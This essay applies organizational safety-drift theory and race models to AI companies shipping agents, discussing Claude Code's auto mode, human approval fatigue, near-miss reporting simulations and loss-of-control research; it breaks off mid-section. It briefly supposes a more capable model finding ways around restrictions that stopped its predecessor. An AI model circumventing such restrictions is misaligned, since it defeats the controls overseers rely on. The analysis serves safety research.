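# Competitive pressure and safety drift in how AI companies deploy agents

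## How organizations drift toward accidents, and why the idea is applied to AI companies

Safety drift is an organization's gradual movement toward accidents through changes in everyday practice that each seem reasonable to the people making them. Researchers developed the idea by studying disasters in shipping, aviation, spaceflight and the chemical and nuclear industries. In many cases, they found years of small cutbacks but no single reckless decision that could explain the disaster. The idea is relevant to AI companies because they now compete to sell agents, which are AI systems that run code, browse the web or send messages for a user with little supervision. With each release, each company decides how little supervision its agents get, under pressure of time and money.

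Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, at first asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative" and safe, with the drawback that users could not start a large task and walk away. Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stopped looking closely at what they were approving. Some turned the prompts off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

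Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company released it as a preview in March, opened it to everyone in July and made it the default on several subscription plans in August. By December *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's manual, listed it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code. Anthropic argues that this makes users safer because the classifier does better than a typical person clicking through prompts. Amazon made a similar change to its programming tool Kiro in November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in a sample week users had approved 97.1% of requests, and that 13.4% of command-line sessions had begun with all tools trusted in advance.

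Each of these steps has a sensible reason, as did most of the steps that led to the disasters in the safety literature. A good reason for the latest step is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't drifting.

### Three boundaries and two gradients

The best-known account of the mechanism comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) starts from the observation that people at work never follow rules to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction cannot foresee every local condition or the other tasks workers must do in the same time. Civil servants can even protest simply by following the rules exactly. An organization's operating point, meaning how it actually works, can therefore differ from its written procedures.

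Rasmussen described an organization's practice as moving within a space with three boundaries. If practice crosses the first, the organization fails economically. If it crosses the second, the work is more than people can or will do. Crossing the third, the safety boundary, produces serious accidents.

Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom. As conditions change from day to day, they try a different order of tasks, a shortcut, or another tool. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a gas. The variations have no overall direction on their own, but two steady pressures give them one. Managers create an efficiency gradient by pushing for cheaper and faster work, which moves practice away from economic failure. Workers find a workload gradient for themselves as they notice which variations take less effort. Variations that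 save money or effort tend to survive, and the others disappear. Practice therefore moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and toward the safety boundary, without anyone having to intend it. Rasmussen called this result "very likely" rather than inevitable.

Nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, so people rely on a perceived boundary, where they believe danger begins. Rasmussen's diagram shows an error margin between the perceived boundary and the true one. If people come to believe that danger begins further out than they used to think, this margin shrinks while everyone still feels well inside the limit. A counter-gradient, such as a campaign for a "safety culture", pushes practice away from the boundary for as long as it lasts.

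### How layers of defense hide the movement

Hazardous industries usually stack several safeguards, so that if one fails, another still catches the problem. Rasmussen warned that this redundancy can hide lapses. When someone skips a check, the other safeguards hold, so that person gets no warning, and people elsewhere go on assuming that the check is in place.

Risk can grow substantially before an accident reveals it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once a month, and three independent checks each miss one case in ten. All three will miss the same case once in a thousand months on average, or about once in 83 years. If one check lapses, the expected wait for an accident falls to about eight years, and if a second lapses, it falls to ten months. Even after the first lapse, when the risk is ten times higher, most managers would still finish several years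 in the job without seeing an accident.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's case page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), lists 193 deaths; the formal investigation had confirmed 188. Rasmussen traced the accident to reduced stability and a changed docking procedure. The ship had become less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their trucks, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. The docking procedure had changed because operations managers had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew worked under time pressure with habits that had become unsafe. Separate departments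 had each been trying to save time or cost, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the final human act that set off the disaster, another would very likely have set it off later. That is hard to test, since nobody can replay the ferry company's history. His evidence also comes largely from disasters, including Zeebrugge and the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These cases cannot show how many firms took the same shortcuts without harm, or noticed and pulled back. Rasmussen himself mentions field studies of aircraft carriers whose crews stayed highly reliable under pressure by constantly learning, so drift seems best treated as a tendency that some organizations resist.

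### Why people inside do not notice

Rasmussen's gradients explain the pressure toward accidents, but they explain less well why trained engineers give in to it when the evidence is in front of them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that problem through the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in Challenger's boosters and kept hot gas from escaping. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan went to the archives expecting a case of misconduct but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process.

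The shuttle's O-rings had been eroding for years. Each time, engineers studied the damage and applied a fix, and the shuttle came back. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing *Challenger* with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Vaughan describes how the danger signals looked at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none. Others were weak, because an event outside the expected range seemed so unusual that nobody expected it again. Still others came so often that they seemed part of normal operation. Vaughan calls the result the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing bad has followed.

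NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time for a long analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The agency's four-tier launch review did not help much, although it was adversarial and open to all. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their engineering information, so each tier passed on the judgment of the one below. Everyone knew about the erosion, but its seriousness was lost as information moved up the tiers, an effect that Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

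Sidney Dekker calls the whole process "drift into failure", and adds that the written rules can drift along with the practice, with committees and regulators agreeing at every step. His example in *Why we need new accident models* is the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. A screw mechanism that moved the aircraft's horizontal tail had worn out for lack of grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval rose to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Each extension after 1985 lengthened the interval by at most about 60%, but the final interval was over eight times the original 300 hours.

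Dekker attributes much of this to lopsided feedback. An airline immediately sees the hours it saves with a longer interval, but it can't see the safety it gives up. Every safe landing makes the last extension seem justified, and that extension becomes the starting point for the next.

### What Rasmussen thought would help

Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because people adapt to added safety by taking more risks. He cited studies of anti-lock car brakes in which drivers appeared to do this. A redesign meant to widen the margin can even make matters worse if it leaves less room for recovery once someone goes too far.

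He thinks campaigns for safety culture work, but only as continuous pressure against the other pressures. NASA's history after *Challenger* supports this view. A presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. Vaughan writes that NASA set up the office without that authority, and that the safety staff at its centers were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Other reforms brought improvements that were lost over the years, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another crew of seven. Foam loss was another problem that NASA had come to accept.

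Rasmussen considered it more promising to find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practice handling them. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than insisting on a very wide margin that will shrink unpredictably under pressure. He based this view on reasoning about how people adapt, so the support for it is less direct than the evidence that campaigns fade. His view suggests a practical tool, the boundary marker, which is a measurable limit set in advance to warn people before they reach the safety boundary.

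### The model at an AI company

Rasmussen expected more drift where technology changes faster than management and much faster than law, where systems are so connected that one decision has wide effects, and where competition makes organizations focus on short-term survival. AI companies meet all three conditions. For example, auto mode went from preview to default in under five months, while Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to write detailed safety rules.

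He wrote about ships and industrial plants, so any translation to AI companies is an analogy. It runs roughly like this:

| Part of the model | Counterpart at a company that ships agents |
|---|---|
| Boundary of economic failure | Running out of money, or losing customers to a rival whose agent needs less attention |
| Boundary of unacceptable workload | More testing, review and approving than staff or users will put up with |
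| Safety boundary | The point past which agents cause serious harm; its place is unknown |
| Perceived boundary | What staff and users believe an agent can safely do alone |
| Efficiency gradient | Launch dates, revenue targets, rivals' releases |
| Workload gradient | Approving without reading, reusing an old test |
| Local variation | Teams and users trying new tools, settings and permissions |
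| Counter-gradient | Safety teams, outside scrutiny, and safety frameworks (published policies that tie model capabilities to safeguards) |
| Layers of defense | Human approval, permission rules, classifiers, isolated test environments, monitoring |

Claude Code's approval prompts fit the table well. Human approval was one of several layers of protection, and it may have weakened long before Anthropic changed the default, without any visible sign. Anthropic's safety claim for auto mode also follows a pattern that Dekker describes. The company compares the classifier with how users respond to the prompts today, when fatigue has already made them less careful, rather than with the original design's assumption that a person reads each request.

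The same facts can be read more favorably. Perhaps few users ever reviewed actions attentively, in which case current behavior is the right baseline. A 93% approval rate does not prove inattention, since a good agent mostly proposes harmless actions. The change also made some controls stricter. In auto mode, Anthropic sets aside any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code without review.

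The analogy is looser in other places. A ferry line employs its crew, but customers determine much of an agent's operating point by choosing their own settings and deciding which files and accounts the agent can reach. Rasmussen could also work backward from accidents that had happened. The agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were closer to near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did little or none, so the position of the true boundary remains uncertain.

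The safety boundary is the part of Rasmussen's diagram that fits AI agents least well. In the diagram, the boundary stays still while practice moves toward it. With agents, the boundary also moves, because their abilities change with each new model. A more reliable model may make fewer destructive mistakes, which widens the safety margin under the same settings. A more capable model may find a way around a restriction that stopped its predecessor, which narrows the margin even though nobody has relaxed the rules. A single release can do both. A company can therefore end up closer to an accident without changing its rules, or further from one after loosening them.

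*Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog essay on safety theory, compares Rasmussen with David Woods, a researcher who, unlike Rasmussen, allows for the boundary to move. Woods asks how a system can extend the range of conditions it handles as it nears the limit of that range, and he worries that pressure for speed and economy makes it brittle there instead. His version fits AI companies better in this respect because better safeguards can move the boundary outward.

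Rasmussen's preferred remedy, stating the conditions of safe operation explicitly, is harder to apply when the boundary of safe operation moves. He noted that engineers could do this for tightly structured plants such as nuclear reactors, but that methods for less structured work were still being researched. A programming agent that thousands of people connect to different systems belongs with the less structured work, and a limit measured on one model may be wrong for the next.

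## A simple simulation of drift across product releases

Rasmussen's diagram shows the direction in which an organization tends to move, but not how fast it moves or under what conditions it would stop before an accident. To work those out, researchers have assigned numbers to the pressures and simulated their effects on a computer. Several have used system dynamics, a method for modeling how quantities in an organization affect one another over time.

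Marais (2005) explains the three building blocks of such a simulation in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT doctoral thesis. The first is a reinforcing loop, in which a change amplifies itself, as when success raises expectations and higher expectations increase the pressure to succeed. The second is a balancing loop, in which a gap between the current state and a goal prompts action that closes the gap. The third is a delay between a cause and its effect. Delays cause much of the trouble. In Marais's example, a helmsman in a narrow channel turns the rudder, sees no response, turns it further, and then finds the ship heading for the opposite side.

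Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's account into a model of this kind in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017). In the model, pressure to improve performance shifts the boundary of acceptable performance, which can push an organization toward "flirting with the margin", where the risk of a catastrophic failure is very high. Their simulations reproduced the behavior that Rasmussen and others had described in a variety of scenarios, and further runs suggested some ways to make the system safer. Because they built the model from Rasmussen's description, the match mainly shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift if they work as he said. Finding out whether they work that way in a particular company requires data from that company.

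### Why the pressure keeps winning

Like Dekker, Marais attributes drift to uneven feedback, but she thinks the unevenness comes from timing, because a company measures performance in the short term and can observe safety only over years. If managers look further ahead, they also count the cost of a possible accident, and much of the conflict between speed and safety disappears. This argument works best where a company pays for its own accidents, since looking further ahead changes its calculation less if most of the harm falls on other people.

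Marais draws the trade-off as a curve called the performance-safety barrier. It marks the most performance an organization can get at each level of safety work, given its resources and the design of its systems. More money or a better design moves the curve outward, so performance and safety can both improve. Budget cuts move it inward, and an organization that changes nothing else may then be aiming for more than it can safely deliver. She advises operating slightly inside the curve, since nobody knows exactly where the curve is or where the organization is relative to it.

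Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, applied similar ideas to NASA after the loss of *Columbia*. They began with a small model of a few feedback loops. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often, while budget cuts and growing complacency reduced safety work. Accidents usually came years after the cuts, so managers saw no harm and cut again. In the simulation, risk rose and fell in long cycles, rising unnoticed while the program looked healthy. They concluded that an organization should examine safety most carefully when it seems to be doing very well.

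Marais describes a similar cycle as a swing between two kinds of error. After an accident, an organization worries about launching when it should not, but as the memory fades, it worries more about missed launches. She writes that NASA engineers in the Apollo years had to prove that a flight was safe, whereas before both shuttle disasters they had to prove that it was unsafe.

Dulac and colleagues then built a much larger model from nine connected parts, including launch rate, safety staffing, and how NASA learned from incidents. They drew on interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, and Leveson's long association with the agency. One experiment showed that risk can rise suddenly even when a safeguard changes gradually. As they raised the share of work that NASA gave to contractors, risk hardly changed until the agency could no longer oversee and integrate that work,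 and then it rose steeply.

NASA also asked the team to study its new Independent Technical Authority, a structure meant to make safety decisions less dependent on project managers. The team ran the model 200 times, varying the authority's starting conditions by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, though it became less effective as people came to see safety as a solved problem. In the rest, it gained influence at first, then lost it. After accidents occurred, money went to safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use it well. Its overwhelmed staff issued waivers so that flights could continue.

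The 75% depends on the ranges chosen for the simulation, so it doesn't forecast how often safety offices succeed. The two paths are more useful than the percentage. In both, the safety team's influence rises at first, so a good first year is weak evidence of how the team will do in its fifth.

### Seventeen quiet releases

A much smaller example, with invented numbers, can show the core of the mechanism. Suppose a single scale describes practice at a company that ships agents, and a higher number means more freedom for the agents and less supervision. The true safety boundary is at 100, but nobody knows that. Staff believe danger begins at 70, and practice starts at 66.

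With each release, the company moves practice halfway to the perceived boundary, because rivals, managers and tired reviewers all favor using the available room. If nothing goes wrong, staff conclude that they had been slightly too cautious, and the perceived boundary moves out by 2. The first release takes practice from 66 to 68, the perceived boundary then moves from 70 to 72, and the second release takes practice to 70. After *n* such releases, practice is at 66 + 2*n*.

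| Quiet releases so far | Practice | Perceived boundary | Perceived margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 70 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 76 | 80 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 86 | 90 | 4 | 14 |
| 15 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 98 | 102 | 4 | 2 |

Release 17 takes practice to 100. The true margin, which nobody could see, has now shrunk from 34 to 0. The perceived margin was 4 before every release, so a manager who checked whether the company was keeping its usual safety margin would have found no change.

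Marais criticizes Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance, which she reads as saying that an organization officially accepts a little more risk each time a problem recurs. She objects that nobody at NASA knowingly did so. When engineers found 0.053 inches of erosion on an O-ring from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, the O-rings had not become any less likely to seal. The engineers had new evidence about an existing risk, and they misjudged it. In the simulation, too, nobody knowingly accepts more danger, since every step stays inside the perceived boundary. But practice in the simulation does move outward, as it did when Alaska Airlines stretched its greasing interval, so the simulation fits that case better than it fits the O-rings.

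Changing the rules one at a time shows that the rule for moving the perceived boundary matters most, because in the long run practice can move only as fast as people's beliefs about what is safe. If the company closes only a quarter of the gap with each release, practice reaches 100 at release 19, just two releases later than before. If the company stays as eager as before but the perceived boundary moves by 1 after a quiet release, practice takes about 32 releases to reach 100. If quiet releases never move the perceived boundary, practice rises gradually to 70 and stays there.

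A quiet release should usually change those beliefs very little. In the earlier example of a monthly danger and three independent checks, 99.9% of months pass without an accident, and 99% still do after one check lapses. A quiet month therefore shifts the odds in favor of the intact system by less than 1%, even though the lapse makes an accident ten times as likely. Staff who relax noticeably after each quiet release are treating it as much stronger evidence of safety than it is, at least when serious accidents are this rare.

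### What near-miss reports do to the margin

Near misses carry more information, because they can become common well before an accident happens. Suppose the chance of a near miss in any release is (*x* − 60)/40 at practice level *x*, which is zero at 60, 25% at 70, 50% at 80 and 100% at 100. If staff report a near miss, the perceived boundary moves in by 6, but if nobody reports it, the release looks quiet and the perceived boundary moves out by 2 as before.

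One report cancels three quiet releases, so drift stops on average when one release in four brings a report. If *q* is the chance that a release brings a reported near miss, the perceived boundary moves by an average of 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 2 − 8*q* per release, which is zero when *q* is one quarter. If staff report a share *r* of near misses, then *q* = *r*(*x* − 60)/40, and practice settles near 60 + 10/*r*.

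| Share of near misses reported | Average practice at release 17 | Where practice settles | True margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Half | 78 | 80 | 20 |
| One third | 83 | 90 | 10 |
| One quarter | 87 | 100 | 0 |
| None | 100 | Nowhere | None |

Reducing the share of near misses reported from all to half removes 10 points of margin, and reducing it from half to a quarter removes another 20. Below a quarter, reports can't stop the drift, since even a near miss in every release would produce fewer than one report every four releases. The damage takes time to appear. At release 17, a company that receives reports of a quarter of its near misses is still 13 points short of the boundary on average, and it could easily take its record so far as proof that its reporting works.

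Practice keeps moving after it settles. *Going Solid* (2005), which applies Rasmussen's model to patient safety, treats a continuously moving operating point as stable when its movements are small. In the simulation, practice typically strays about 5 points either side of 70 under full reporting, and about 8 points either side of 80 when staff report half. The wider swings matter because they start closer to the boundary. With half reporting, 11 releases in a row without a report are enough to bring practice from 80 to the boundary on the next release, and the chance of such a run is about 1 in 130. With full reporting, it takes 16 such releases to get there from 70, and the chance is below one in ten million.

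A manager can't tell these companies apart by the number of reports. Once practice has settled, each company receives a report in one release out of four, whether its practice is at 70, at 80 or right at the boundary. The company with full reporting has few near misses and hears about all of them, while the company with quarter reporting has one in nearly every release and hears about a quarter of them. A rising count is also ambiguous, because practice may be moving outward or staff may be reporting a larger share of near misses.

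Dulac and colleagues found a related problem when they looked for early signs of trouble in their NASA model. The number of accumulated waivers of safety requirements grew noticeably only once risk was already rising fast, too late to be a good warning. The number of problems under investigation changed sooner. They cautioned that the people in charge might not hear about existing problems, and suggested checking against an independent source such as NASA's database of reported problems. They also doubted that any single measure would be enough.

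An AI company could run an equivalent check by searching a sample of agent logs for near misses and counting how many had already reached the safety staff. This would let it estimate *r*, which it cannot do from the number of reports alone. The estimate would still omit near misses that the logs do not record or the searchers do not recognize.

The share of near misses that people report can change quickly. Marais cites research on pilots in the United States who were involved in near-collisions. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave immunity from prosecution to pilots who reported them, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to a sixth of that level. If the skies were about equally dangerous throughout, pilots ended up reporting half as often as they had before the immunity. In the release example, a six-fold fall from full reporting would leave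 one near miss in six reported, which is too few to keep practice short of the boundary. If a company disciplines an engineer for an agent's mistake, a similar fall in reporting could remove much of its margin, even if its permission settings stay the same.

### What the result depends on

The example assumes that each report changes what people believe by a certain amount. If each reported near miss moved the perceived boundary in by only 2, drift would stop only when every second release brought a report. Practice would then settle at 80 even with full reporting, and at 100 with half. With a response of 14, one report in eight releases would be enough, and a company that heard about only a quarter of its near misses would settle at 80 instead of at the boundary. Acting firmly on the reports a company receives can therefore make up for some of the missing ones, while collecting more reports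 helps much less if the company does little about them.

The simulation also assumes that a company can tighten its practice as easily as it loosens it. Taking a permission away from customers may be harder than granting it. If a company never took permissions away, each lucky run of quiet releases would loosen practice permanently, and practice would ratchet toward the boundary even with fairly good reporting.

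Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a hint of this asymmetry. They assembled a picture of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks, regulation and similar documents, and studied how it would govern coding agents used inside the company. In that picture, someone has the authority to widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but no one is named as having the authority to narrow it. They also found that code review, the only later check on the rules that restrict agents, assesses each change separately and not the total effect of many changes. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it, but the finding shows where a real company might have no one responsible for narrowing a deployment.

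Another assumption is that investigators can keep up with the problems. In the NASA model, more problems at first led to more investigations. Past a certain load, though, investigators cut corners, their fixes got worse, and more problems came in. In the example, a smaller share of near misses would have any effect as practice moved outward, just when the company most needed them to.

Good safety can weaken the signal too. Marais describes organizations that remove so many small incidents that they stop noticing how their systems behave. One remedy she discusses is to count milder events as incidents as serious ones become rarer. Suppose the company in the example did this, so that the chance of an event was (*x* − 50)/50, and reacted to each event as strongly as before. With full reporting, practice would settle at 62.5 instead of 70. But staff may react less strongly to trivial events,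 and too many trivial reports could overwhelm the investigators.

The assumption least likely to hold for AI agents is that near misses become steadily more common on the way to an accident. Some serious failures might come without a milder version first, for instance if an agent gained a new ability between releases. The boundary can also move. Suppose a new model moves the true boundary from 100 to 80, and near misses also start 20 points earlier. Reports would eventually restore the previous margin. But a company where half of near misses are reported is at about 80 on the day of the release, so it would be at the boundary before the first report could arrive. Feedback from past releases protects against slow drift much better than against a sudden change in the model, which a company needs to test for before release.

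### Why nobody has fitted such a model to an AI company

To calibrate the example to a real company, a researcher would need to rate its practice on a scale, find out what its staff believe is safe, count near misses, including unreported ones, and measure how far the company pulls back after each report. None of the published models discussed here has been calibrated this way to an AI company.

Much of the obstacle is a lack of access to company data. Carlucci and colleagues chose a generic developer partly because a definitive risk assessment would need operational data that companies do not publish. They also decided against estimating the probability of each step toward a loss of control, because there is no established way to break such an event into measurable steps, tests of models' tendency to misbehave are still immature, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to take a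 base rate. Outside inspections have so far supplied little of the missing information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of organizational safety are not common in AI.

Even a researcher with full access would have trouble measuring drift. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to observe drift in software systems and explains why ordinary monitoring does it badly. Signals such as effort and remaining margin are often shares of a whole, so when one part grows, another has to shrink. Standard anomaly detection can then confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk. Software also changes so fast that a fixed set of measurements may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict. An AI company that changes its model, tools and permissions several times a year would face both problems.

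The newer simulations address other questions. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, from a 2026 project of the research program AI Safety Camp, traces how AI progress, public harm and regulation affect one another across society. Its builders scaled every variable from 0 to 1, based the links between variables on their own beliefs about cause and effect, and postponed testing how much the results change with the inputs. They value the model mainly because building it forced them to make vague assumptions precise, and that seems to be about what an uncalibrated model can offer.

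Some recent work examines the competition companies face rather than their internal practices. In *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, language models play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek in a race, each acting for the company that made it. A model's behavior in such a game is poor evidence of how that company's staff handle a near miss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider and the firms that build on its AI, and assumes a curve linking accidents to the amount of safety training data. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is closer to the subject of drift, but it relies on theory and three historical disasters and includes no simulation.

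Companies in other industries have built such models themselves. Riney and Newton (2015), in a paper copyrighted by Boeing, describe two projects at one company that modeled safety dynamics, one of them for hazardous operations. Riney, a manager, sponsored both projects, and Newton did the modeling. An AI company could do the same with its own logs and incident reports. It could start with the share of near misses that staff report, because in the release example changing that share alone makes the difference between a margin of 30 and no margin.

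## How competition between AI companies pushes on safety work

The company in the release example always moved halfway to the perceived boundary, but real companies face stronger or weaker pressure at different times. A company with no close rival can withstand a delay that would drive away another company's largest customers. Estimating this pressure, called the efficiency gradient, means comparing what a company gains by doing a little less safety work with what it stands to lose. Game theorists have modeled this choice for more than a decade, but there is much less field data on it.

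### Races with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

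Suppose *n* teams are in the race and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, where *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases, and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

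Information changes the result. The table applies their formulas to a race in which *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the disaster risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

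Enmity is probably the assumption that matters most for companies selling agents. A company that comes second in this market still has customers, so a rival's success is far from a disaster. In the table's first row, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more instead of calculating the best choice. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed *s*, but may suffer a setback that destroys their earnings.

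When the final prize is close and much larger than everyday income, the outcome depends on the chance *p* of a setback. Two safe developers each get half the prize on average. Two unsafe ones get it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* is 1.5. But an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behavior keeps spreading until *p* passes 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% for the same *s*. Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all be better off safe, and adding teams widens that range.

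When the prize is distant and regular income matters more, safe strategies tend to win, and the chance of being caught cutting corners becomes important. Agent companies seem to be in both situations at once, since they earn monthly revenue from customers and hope for a much larger prize later. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which cutting corners raises welfare, but they measured welfare as the developers' average payoff. Counting harm to users and bystanders could reverse that finding.

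### Two companies and a testing budget

A smaller example with invented numbers separates the parts of the gradient. Two equal companies compete for a prize of 100 and would normally split it. If only one company cuts its testing, it wins 80% of the time. Any company that cuts testing also has a 10% chance of an accident in which it loses *L*. The table shows one company's expected result.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
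|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 50 | 20 |
| Company cuts testing | 80 − 0.1*L* | 50 − 0.1*L* |

Whatever its rival does, a company that cuts safety work adds 30 to its payoff and subtracts 0.1*L*, so it gains by cutting as long as *L* is below 300, three times the whole prize. If both companies cut, they split the prize as before, and each takes on the accident risk without gaining a larger share. With *L* at 200, each ends up with 30 instead of 50.

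The efficiency gradient is the extra chance of winning times the prize, minus the added chance of an accident times its cost to the company, *L*. In this example, it is 30 − 0.1*L*. *L* includes only the part of the harm that the company pays for. If an accident does 1,000 worth of damage and the company pays a fifth of it, *L* is 200, the gradient is 10, and cutting safety work is still profitable.

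Managers decide whether to cut testing based on what they believe the accident risk is, so releases without accidents can strengthen the incentive to cut even if rivals do nothing new. Suppose *L*, the loss from an accident, is 400. If managers believe the risk is 10%, the expected loss is 40 and the company keeps testing. If a run of releases without accidents persuades them that the risk is 5%, the expected loss falls to 20 and cutting becomes attractive.

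The risk of a catastrophe does less to discourage racing when competitors share the loss. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts both racers, and the loss cancels out when each compares its options, so they race however large the loss is. In the two-company example, a large enough loss *L* stops the race because it falls on the company that cut safety work. Losses from agent accidents can fall mainly on one company or be shared. A deleted customer database mostly hurts the seller of that agent, while a scandal that turns the public against all agents hurts every seller.

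Companies also compete again at each release, which can support restraint. With *L* at 150, a company that abandons restraint while its rival maintains it gets 65 instead of 50. If the rival notices and cuts testing from then on, each gets 35 per release, 15 less than under mutual restraint. Abandoning restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the company values each release less than half as much as the one before it. If the rival takes two releases to notice, that threshold rises from 50% to about 71%, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

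Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When disaster risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are. Restraint is harder when firms can temporarily hide internal capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk would stop only if their rivals stopped, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

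This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes races more dangerous. But teams in their model choose only once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps a team decide how much risk to take. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, which is closer to the situation of companies that ship several versions a year.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They reach it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds everyone. Antitrust law may complicate such a rule if the companies write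 it themselves. These figures are illustrative. Gan set the strength of competition to make the simulated companies race at an assumed speed, so the model cannot be used to measure how strong competition really is. It also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' final payoff.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition and finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms in the model race even though winning has a negative expected value for them.

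### How people behaved in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people to take part in such a race through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African.

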